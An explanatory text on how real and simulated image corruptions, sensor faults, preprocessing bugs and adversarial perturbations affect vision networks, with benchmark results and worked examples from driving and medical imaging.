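A camera's picture of a sign can degrade as light passes through the air and the lens, when the sensor records that light, or when software turns the sensor's signal into an image.

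Fog droplets scatter light from a sign away from the camera and scatter daylight towards the camera. If contrast falls to 5% over 100 metres of fog, a sign 50 metres away keeps √0.05, or 22%, of its contrast, and one 25 metres away keeps 47%. Rain and snow also hide parts of the sign.

A lens focused at the wrong distance spreads each point of the sign over a small disc, so neighbouring pixels mix. Drops and frost on the glass bend or block the light. Glare from a low sun adds light across the picture, and wherever the total exceeds the sensor's maximum, the pixels are white and the detail is lost.

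The sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average typically varies by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10%. This *shot noise* makes night pictures grainy. A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur. If a camera with 20 pixels per degree turns at 20 degrees a second, an exposure of 1/50 of a second smears each point over 8 pixels. An exposure of 1/500 of a second cuts the smear to 0.8 pixels, but the sensor collects a tenth as many photons, so shot noise is about three times as large relative to the signal.

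The camera's software then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and often compresses the result. JPEG compression rounds off the fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out that the original electrical signal limits what this processing can achieve.

### Why fine detail is fragile

Convolutional networks compute their first features from patches a few pixels wide. Suppose a patch has one-pixel stripes with values of 0.4 and 0.6, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the next, giving a response of size 0.2. A blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour turns the whole patch into 0.5 and removes the response. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel leaves the stripes in place but typically changes the response by 0.14, almost as much as the response itself. The same noise typically changes the average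 brightness of a 40 by 40 pixel patch by only 0.0025. Fog weakens large features as well as small ones. If it reduces contrast to 22%, the difference between a sign's white face and its black digits shrinks by the same proportion as the difference between the stripes.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that networks can rely heavily on fine detail. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with broad shapes in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. Networks trained and tested on only the high frequencies of ImageNet pictures, which people can barely see, were right more than half the time. Networks given only the low frequencies, which look like coarse blobs of colour, were right more than 30% of the time. Both kinds of information help on clean pictures, so ordinary training does not favour the kind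 that survives bad conditions.

A popular explanation is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. It comes from an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People tended to go by the shape and networks by the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that the texture also filled the background, which gave it more weight, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

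Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. People kept 76% after the shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62%, so the weakness is not built into the network's design.

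The 80% figure may understate how much the network needs texture, because a similar filter left about half the texture in place in Burgert and colleagues' own measurements. The dispute matters less than it seems for blur, because a Gaussian blur removed about two thirds of the texture and a third of the shape information in the same measurements, so it would harm a network that relied on either.

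### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of these effects. It applies 15 types of simulated corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test set. The rules discourage training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

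Corruption types differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of pictures a network gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, its *corruption error* is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)]

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

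Suppose a network's error rates in fog, from thinnest to thickest, are 34%, 42%, 50%, 58% and 66%, and AlexNet's are 54%, 62%, 70%, 76% and 83%. The sums are 250 and 345, so the network's corruption error is 250/345, or 72%. Suppose the new network also makes fewer errors on clean pictures, 24% compared with AlexNet's 44%. Subtracting each network's clean error rate from its fog error rates before taking the ratio gives the *relative* corruption error, which measures only the extra errors that fog causes. It is 130/125, or 104%, so fog raises the new network's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

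In the first results, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Lower is better on both measures, and AlexNet scores 100 on each. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in robustness since AlexNet had come mostly from better accuracy in general. Larger models did better on both measures, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

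They also made sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture's scale changed, much as a road sign grows when a car approaches it, a ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Recent networks have far lower scores. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a network trained on unlabelled pictures, compares it with several others:

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | mCE |
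|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, in the first results | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| PE | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means it gets at most 19.6% of the corrupted pictures wrong on average, because AlexNet's error rate can't exceed 100%. Clean accuracy no longer explains the differences, since SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures but has an mCE ten points higher. These networks are very large, and most of them received larger pictures than ResNet-50 normally does, which may account for part of the improvement. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 and 42.6, apparently on the same measure, for two networks with 57 and 99 million weights.

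### The type of corruption can matter more than its strength

Corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's, so it doesn't show how hard each type is in absolute terms. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports plain accuracy for a CLIP model, which shows the differences in difficulty directly.

| Corruption | Typical cause | ResNet-50, corruption error | CLIP, accuracy |
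|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | 80% | 13.0% |
| Shot noise | Random arrival of photons | 82% | 14.4% |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | 83% | 13.7% |
| Defocus blur | Wrong focus | 75% | 24.1% |
| Glass blur | Frosted glass | 89% | 15.8% |
| Motion blur | Moving camera | 78% | 25.0% |
| Zoom blur | Camera moving towards the object | 80% | 26.6% |
| Snow | Weather | 78% | 32.6% |
| Frost | Ice on the lens or window | 75% | 30.7% |
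| Fog | Weather | 66% | 37.0% |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | 57% | 55.0% |
| Contrast | Lighting, colour of the object | 71% | 17.6% |
| Elastic distortion | Stretching of small regions | 85% | 13.6% |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a small picture | 77% | 33.0% |
| JPEG | Compression | 77% | 33.5% |

An overall average of 25.7% is therefore a poor guide to how this model would do with a particular camera fault. Severity levels aren't comparable across types of corruption either. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from severity 3 for Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 for shot noise. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically, so a person may also make some of the errors at that level.

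The mismatch between how visible an alteration is and how much it reduces accuracy is even larger in models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open-weight vision-language models on 869 multiple-choice questions, with the images altered in 133 ways that varied in kind and strength. Across nine models, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which is much harder to see, lowered it by 8.1. Glass blur displaces pixels locally and breaks up edges, which darkening leaves in place.

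Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild alterations lowered the score by a point or less. The worst alteration lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. The largest drops came from resampling and geometric distortion, so a car company that checks only for pictures that look bad to its engineers could miss a fault in its own resizing software. For one model, Molmo2-8B, the worst alteration lowered the score by 33.9 points, about 70% of the 48.4 points lost when the picture was removed altogether. Larger models did not clearly do better. The worst drop was 29.4 points for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and 26.3 for one with 4 billion.

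### Simulated and real damage

ImageNet-C's fog is a computed pattern, and its noise is added after the camera has processed the picture. Early evidence suggested that these differences from real corruptions didn't matter much. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on photographs with real blur.

The evidence on weather is mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. The networks were trained on ordinary driving pictures, then tested on simulated corruption at severity 3 and on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

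| Simulated | Real | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so Agnihotri and colleagues go too far, at least for fog, when they conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The low correlation for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. All these correlations also measure only whether the networks that do better on simulated conditions do better on real ones. A correlation can be perfect even if every network does far worse in real snow than in simulated snow.

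Baek and colleagues measured the size of the loss with a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a darkened room and photographed them about 202,000 times, with the ceiling lights on or off and with different exposure times, apertures and sensitivities (ISO). Some results on the test pictures were:

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Best manual setting |
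|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, more pretraining and augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than its average across 27 manual settings, which was 50.2%. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cameras choosing settings that look good to people. A bright screen in a dark room may also mislead the camera. If so, automatic exposure would do less harm in ordinary scenes. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later version of the dataset that uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting to make the test more realistic.

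### Training on damaged pictures

*Augmentation* means altering training pictures at random so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. It works well when developers know what damage to expect, but it often doesn't help with other damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

Training on noisy images can lower a network's accuracy on other corruptions. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to ignore fine detail (high frequencies) and rely more on broad patterns (low frequencies). This helps against noise and many kinds of blur, but fog and low contrast damage the broad patterns. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

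Frequency is not the whole explanation, since training on low-frequency noise did not protect against fog. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the thinnest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. The noise looks nothing like fog, which lowers contrast in an orderly way.

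Visual similarity is a better guide to which corruptions an alteration of the training pictures protects against. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. They measured how close each combination came to each corruption in the features of a separate network. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, closeness predicted error with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like motion blur and protects against it, even though the training includes no blur. Only a small fraction of the altered pictures has to resemble the corruption for the network to benefit.

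Some ImageNet-C scores overstate robustness, because a method can follow the rules by leaving the test's corruptions out of training and still train on near copies of them. Mintun and colleagues built new tests from corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these tests, though some still beat ordinary training.

Baek and colleagues found the same limit with their camera. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways:

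| Added to cropping and flipping | ImageNet-C | Real camera pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple and advanced digital alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real camera pictures | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with the digital alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by six points but didn't help on real camera pictures. Training on real camera pictures improved accuracy on such pictures but hardly at all on ImageNet-C. The training set was small, so digital alterations might transfer better at full scale. Research may rarely cover real conditions like these. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counted 25 methods tested specifically on sensor corruptions and only nine on environmental ones such as lighting and rain.

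### More pretraining

Large pretrained networks perform best on both simulated and real damage. Under automatic exposure, DINOv2-g lost about ten points, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 54. Of the remedies that change only the network, pretraining has the best evidence of helping with many corruptions at once.

As with sketches, those corruptions may not be new to the network, because many web photographs are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested networks trained on computer-generated pictures, which lack such flaws. A ResNet-50 trained this way was right on 5.1% of pictures with shot noise, compared with 56.3% for one trained on real photographs. Part of the gap may come from a difference in accuracy on clean pictures, but the result fits the paper's explanation that training on real photographs makes networks tolerate ordinary damage. Pretraining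 might therefore help much less with a sensor fault that seldom appears in web photographs.

Design still matters among pretrained models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 84 CLIP models in which the type of image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also cites evidence that image corruption moves CLIP's features closer together, both within and between classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

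### Cleaning the picture

A denoising filter is meant to reduce noise in an image before the network receives it. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts random noise to a third, but it also cuts the contrast of one-pixel stripes to a third. More elaborate filters preserve more detail for the same reduction in noise, but they still rely on assumptions about which variation is noise and which is detail.

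Yin and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies before images reached a network improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and low contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising without success, but they lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 74.5 by evening out local contrast in the pictures and retraining the network on them. Because a filter suits the damage it was designed for, a car's software has to identify the damage in an image before applying one.

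Adapting a model while it is in use can also improve accuracy on one kind of corruption and reduce it on another. One method tested in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* raised CLIP's accuracy on pixelated pictures from 33.0% to 38.8% but lowered it on pictures with Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%. The paper's own method gained 0.6 points on average.

Changing the camera's settings prevents some of the damage. EfficientNet-B0 reached 83.8% accuracy with the best manual setting, while OpenCLIP-h, a model roughly 120 times larger, reached 79.1% with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues chose that manual setting using the test results, so a camera that had to select its settings without them would gain less. The best settings also changed with the lighting, and some of the resulting pictures were hard for people to interpret.

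### Lidar, radar and combined sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Each pulse crosses the fog twice, so in the fog described above, an object 50 metres away returns only about 5% of the light it would return in clear air. Raindrops and snowflakes also reflect part of the pulse, and the lidar can register them as objects in front of the car. Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Heavy rain weakens the radar signal somewhat, because raindrops are closer in size to the waves.

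A second sensor helps only if it can measure what the first one no longer can. Radar can detect a vehicle in fog, but it can't read a speed limit sign. A map with stored speed limits is a more useful backup for sign reading.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose a camera misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and a second sensor misses 10%. If the misses are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the second sensor fails only when the camera does, together they still miss 10%, and the camera adds nothing. Camera and lidar both depend on light getting through the fog, so they are likely to fail together more often than camera and radar. A second sensor protects even against corruptions that nobody anticipated, as long as they affect only one of the sensors.

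Combining the measurements can increase the error if the system doesn't detect that one sensor has degraded. Suppose that in clear weather a camera locates a pedestrian's sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 metres and radar with 0.4 metres. The best fixed weights are 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar, which give a combined error of 0.18 metres. If fog raises the camera's error to 1.2 metres and the weights stay the same, the combined error is 0.96 metres, more than twice the radar's error alone. A system that detected the change could lower the camera's weight to 0.1 and reduce the combined error to 0.38 metres.

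## Inputs that no longer show anything recognisable

A grainy picture of a stop sign still makes "stop" more probable than the other 42 labels, but an all-black frame doesn't favour any of them. Ferreira and colleagues call the grainy picture noise and the black frame, which has lost its content, an anomaly. If the camera fails equally often in front of every type of sign, the probability of each label given the black frame, P(Y|X), is the same as its probability without the frame, P(Y), so the frame provides no information about the sign.

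An ordinary classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Suppose it labels every all-black frame "stop", and 2% of the signs on the road are stop signs. It is right on 2% of black frames, by luck. If the most common sign makes up 5% of all signs, no network can be right on more than 5% of these frames.

Unlike a black frame, an image with many displaced pixels, also listed as an anomaly, can sometimes be repaired. If a fault moves each pixel by a fixed rule, an engineer who knows the rule can move the pixels back. The content is still in the data, even though the network can't use it.

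### Failed cameras and missing data

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) list how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. A broken shutter can make the picture entirely black or white, and ice can cover the lens. Water or an electrical overload can stop the camera from producing any pictures. They note that entirely black or white pictures are easy to detect, but the original image is hard to recover.

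They also tested a simulated car that steered using a single front camera, with 150 runs for each of 17 faults. Even when the images were completely black, the car finished some of the runs on straight roads, because it kept driving ahead and nothing was in the way. A test that counted only arrivals would record these runs as successes.

Other faults come and go. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults in cameras, lidar and radar. In a lidar, for example, vibration can loosen a connector and interrupt the data, and ageing timing circuits can drop frames. Public driving datasets for difficult conditions mostly cover weather, so Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded data. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a test for driving systems, simulates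 the continuous loss of some camera views and the random loss of single frames.

Adding sensors makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the probability as 1 − (1 − p)^n for n sensors that each fail with probability p. If each of 12 sensors has a 1% chance of failing on a journey, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 11%.

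### Preprocessing faults

Software can spoil a picture before the network receives it, even when the camera works perfectly. A common mistake is swapping the red and blue channels. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) explains that OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use red, green, blue. If nobody converts between them, the red ring of a speed limit sign turns blue. The paper calls such mistakes "silent errors" because the program runs without an error message.

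Another mistake is to use the wrong numerical scale. Suppose a network was trained on pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white) but receives values from 0 to 1. A black pixel then arrives as 0, which is mid-grey on the network's scale, and the picture loses half its contrast. Forgetting to divide the camera's values of 0 to 255 by 255 makes every input 255 times too large. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as its inputs are scaled up. Valid pictures can't grow that much, but inputs affected by this bug can.

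*ML-EXray* (2021), which presents a tool for finding such bugs in phone apps, measured their effect on several image classifiers:

| Fault | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

*SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy fell even when the deployed system decoded JPEG files with a different program from the one used in training.

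Most of these pictures are not anomalies in the strict sense, because the classifiers still labelled many of them correctly. They also differ from noise, because the damage is systematic and fully reversible once somebody finds the bug. Rejecting every picture or training the network to tolerate errors such as blue speed limit signs would be a poor permanent solution.

### Faults that a single input can't reveal

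A frozen camera on a car keeps sending the last picture it took. If that picture shows an empty road in daylight, it is an ordinary in-distribution input, and the network may describe it correctly. But at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in a second, and the road ahead may no longer be empty. No detector that judges one picture at a time can find this fault, because the picture is normal apart from being out of date.

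*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes an attack that produces a similar stream. The attacker stopped the camera and repeatedly sent one still picture of a stop sign, with rising frame numbers and timestamps 100 milliseconds apart. A check on the data format did not detect anything unusual. A check on the frame numbers raised an alert only at the end of the attack, when the real camera resumed with a number that was out of sequence. A third check compared the timestamps with the actual time between frames and detected a difference. A frozen camera would pass all three checks if its software kept numbering and timing its frames correctly.

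Other sensors can stick at one value or drift slowly away from the true value. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six models that estimate one quantity, such as heart rate or tyre temperature, from the recent readings of several sensors. They simulated ten kinds of fault in one sensor at a time, and noted that faulty readings can stay within the valid physical range. In at least one setting, every model with a single faulty sensor did worse than a constant guess of the training average, which uses no sensor readings.

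### Why rejection is the better goal

Robustness means giving the right answer despite damage to the input, so the input must still contain some evidence of that answer. If developers add all-black pictures with their original labels to the training set, the network can learn from them only how common each sign is. If they black out only the sign, the network may learn the shortcut of guessing it from the background.

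A system that can decline to answer does better. With the rewards that Kang and colleagues used (+1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining), answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the answer is right more than 80% of the time. An all-black frame gives no information about which sign is present, so guessing would be worthwhile only if one sign made up over 80% of all signs. A car that rejects the frame can still use earlier ones, such as a 30 sign it read just before its camera failed.

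Rejecting the whole input is harder to justify if only part of it is lost. A car with a dead camera and a working lidar can still locate a parked truck, so it should reject the camera's data and keep the lidar's. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) explain in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* that this fails in many systems because corrupted features from one sensor contaminate a representation that all the sensors share. Their system includes a camera-based path that doesn't depend on the lidar, and they train it to work alone before they train the fusion. Possenti and colleagues warn that fusion can hide the effects of a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The car might then keep driving without anyone knowing that it has no working backup.

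### Should a network cope with every change that leaves the labels the same?

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, even though the list of labels hasn't changed. An artefact here is something in the picture that doesn't belong to the subject, such as ink on the skin around a mole. If it hides or distorts the evidence a doctor needs, the researchers want the system to discard the answer, even if it happens to be right. They disagree with some other researchers, who think that networks should learn to handle all covariate shift and that detectors should flag only new classes.

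Anthony and colleagues are right about extreme cases such as the all-black frame. It is less clear what to do with images in the middle of the range, where a better network might find evidence that the current one misses, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed boundary. In their own examples, photographs of skin with ink marks or colour charts, the mole is often still visible, so training on more such pictures might remove much of the problem. They argue that privacy and cost often make it impractical to collect medical images with every possible artefact. That is a good practical reason to reject these pictures today, but it doesn't show that no network could classify them.

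The disagreement also affects how researchers score monitors. If a network answers "stop" to every black frame, Guérin and colleagues would count a black frame taken in front of a stop sign as within the model's scope, because the answer is correct, but not an identical frame taken in front of a 30 sign, even though no monitor could tell the two apart. The scoring rule of Ferreira and colleagues has the same problem, because it counts a rejection as a false alarm whenever the network's answer happens to match the true label. They make an exception for novel classes, where rejection always counts as correct, and extending it to anomalies would solve the problem. Their paper gives no table of detection results for anomalies.

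### The invisible gorilla

Anthony and colleagues named their paper after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many of those counting failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Anthony and colleagues tested whether the same is true of detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

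In one study, researchers trained networks on skin photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or charts. They sorted these artefacts by whether their colour was close to the average colour of a skin lesion. They also used chest X-rays with added squares, and photographs of pills and metal nuts with ink marks. The study covered seven benchmarks, three network designs and 11,355 pictures labelled by artefact colour.

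Most methods were worse at detecting artefacts whose colour differed from that of the object the network was trained to examine. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis score, for example, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. On the two sets of real skin artefacts, AUROC fell for dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use a network's internal features and 1.5 points for methods that use its outputs. The AUROC of the output-based methods had less room to fall, since none exceeded 0.77 on the colour charts, while the best feature-based method reached 0.97.

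The missed artefacts lowered classification accuracy by 20 percentage points on pictures with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

The results for some ink colours rest on few pictures. Only 22 skin photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. For the metal nuts, blue ink counted as similar at a colour distance of 40.9, while black counted as dissimilar at an only slightly higher distance of 45.1.

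The X-ray experiment is stronger evidence of a causal link, because the researchers changed the object itself. They trained some networks on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and others on copies with the heart darkened. They then added small squares to the test pictures, each covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones (by about 6%) in networks trained on bright hearts, and dark squares better (by about 4%) in networks trained on darkened hearts.

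Anthony and colleagues suggest that many feature-based methods give less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Colour changes tend to lie along those directions, so the methods underrate even large ones. Removing five of the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, while varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

The size of the artefact also mattered. The researchers left out colour charts that covered 10% or more of the picture, because the methods detected these almost perfectly whatever their colour. The hard cases are therefore small artefacts that leave most of the picture normal. All these results may be optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose each method's best settings separately for each kind of artefact, which a hospital can't do for artefacts it hasn't encountered yet.

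### What simple checks catch

Many severe faults don't require a learned detector. Software can check whether pixel values are in the permitted range, whether the average brightness is plausible, and whether a picture is identical to the previous one. It can also compute the *entropy* of the pixel values, which measures how varied they are:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels with value i. An all-black picture has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 values equally often has 8 bits. Suppose a normal street picture has 7 bits. If missing data turns half of it black, and the other half keeps its 7 bits and contains no black pixels, the entropy falls to 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 bits.

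| Fault | Range | Brightness | Entropy | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-black or all-white frame | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Half the frame black | No | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Frozen frame | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixels shuffled | No | No | No | No |
| Red and blue swapped | No | No | No | No |
| Values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | No | Only over many pictures | No | No |

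The repetition check works even when the car is stationary, because shot noise makes two exposures of the same scene differ slightly. It can raise a false alarm if glare turns every pixel white in two consecutive frames, and it misses a fault that replays several old frames in a loop. The brightness and entropy checks need thresholds, and an unlit country road at night can look much like a covered lens. A timer is enough to detect when no frame arrives.

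Shuffling the pixels or swapping two colour channels leaves the same set of values in the picture, so the range, the average and the entropy don't change. To detect shuffling, software can compare neighbouring pixels, which are usually similar in a real scene. Swapped channels are harder to spot in a single picture, because a ring that looks blue could really be blue. The tool in *ML-EXray* instead runs the same pictures through the app and through a reference version known to be correct, and compares the results after each step. This finds swapped channels with a few lines of code, but only if the developers have such a reference version.

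## Inputs altered on purpose to cause an error

Sensor noise changes a picture at random, and most small random changes do little harm, but an attacker can choose the change. If even one altered version of a stop sign makes a network classify it as an "80" speed limit sign, the attacker can search for that version and use it every time. A network's average accuracy on randomly damaged pictures is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy against an attacker.

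Suppose a picture has 10,000 values, and the attacker may raise each by one brightness step, lower it by one, or leave it alone. That gives 3^10,000 possible versions, a number with 4,772 digits. If one version in a billion causes an error, a test on a million random versions will almost certainly find no errors, although more than 10^4,700 versions cause one.

Researchers measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. They usually limit the changes by setting ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 allows a change of eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Nobody can check every altered version of a picture, so researchers run attacks that search for errors and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly. A weak attack misses some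 errors, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

### The gradient sign step

Training uses the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker can use the gradient with respect to the pixels to make it larger. If g_i is the gradient for pixel value i, a small change η_i in each value changes the loss by approximately

Σ g_i · η_i

When no η_i may exceed ε in size, each term is largest if η_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best change is therefore

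x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradients' sizes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only one gradient calculation per picture.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough to cause an error. Suppose its score for "80" minus its score for "30" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε = 0.01 and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount, the difference rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.5 higher for "30" now scores 0.5 higher for "80". If the direction of each change were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the difference would typically move by only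 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several classifiers:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Errors on altered pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with softmax | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Even at an ε of 0.25, people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly pure black and white. An ε of 0.007 was enough to make the network confidently label an ImageNet photograph of a panda as a gibbon. OpenAI uses that photograph to introduce the subject.

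### Repeated steps and borrowed networks

The one-step method assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the step grows. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites ImageNet tests in which the error rate stayed at about 63–69% as ε, the limit on the size of the change, increased from 2 to 32, apparently on the scale of 0 to 255.

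An iterated attack recomputes the gradient as it goes:

1. Take a small gradient sign step.
2. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value.
3. Compute the gradient at the new picture and repeat.

Researchers usually call this *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising it for the right one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the targeted and iterated versions.

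Even a 100-step attack can miss errors that other attacks find. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, with ε = 4/255. One of them, a ResNet-101, classified 46.5% of pictures correctly under a 100-step attack, but 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

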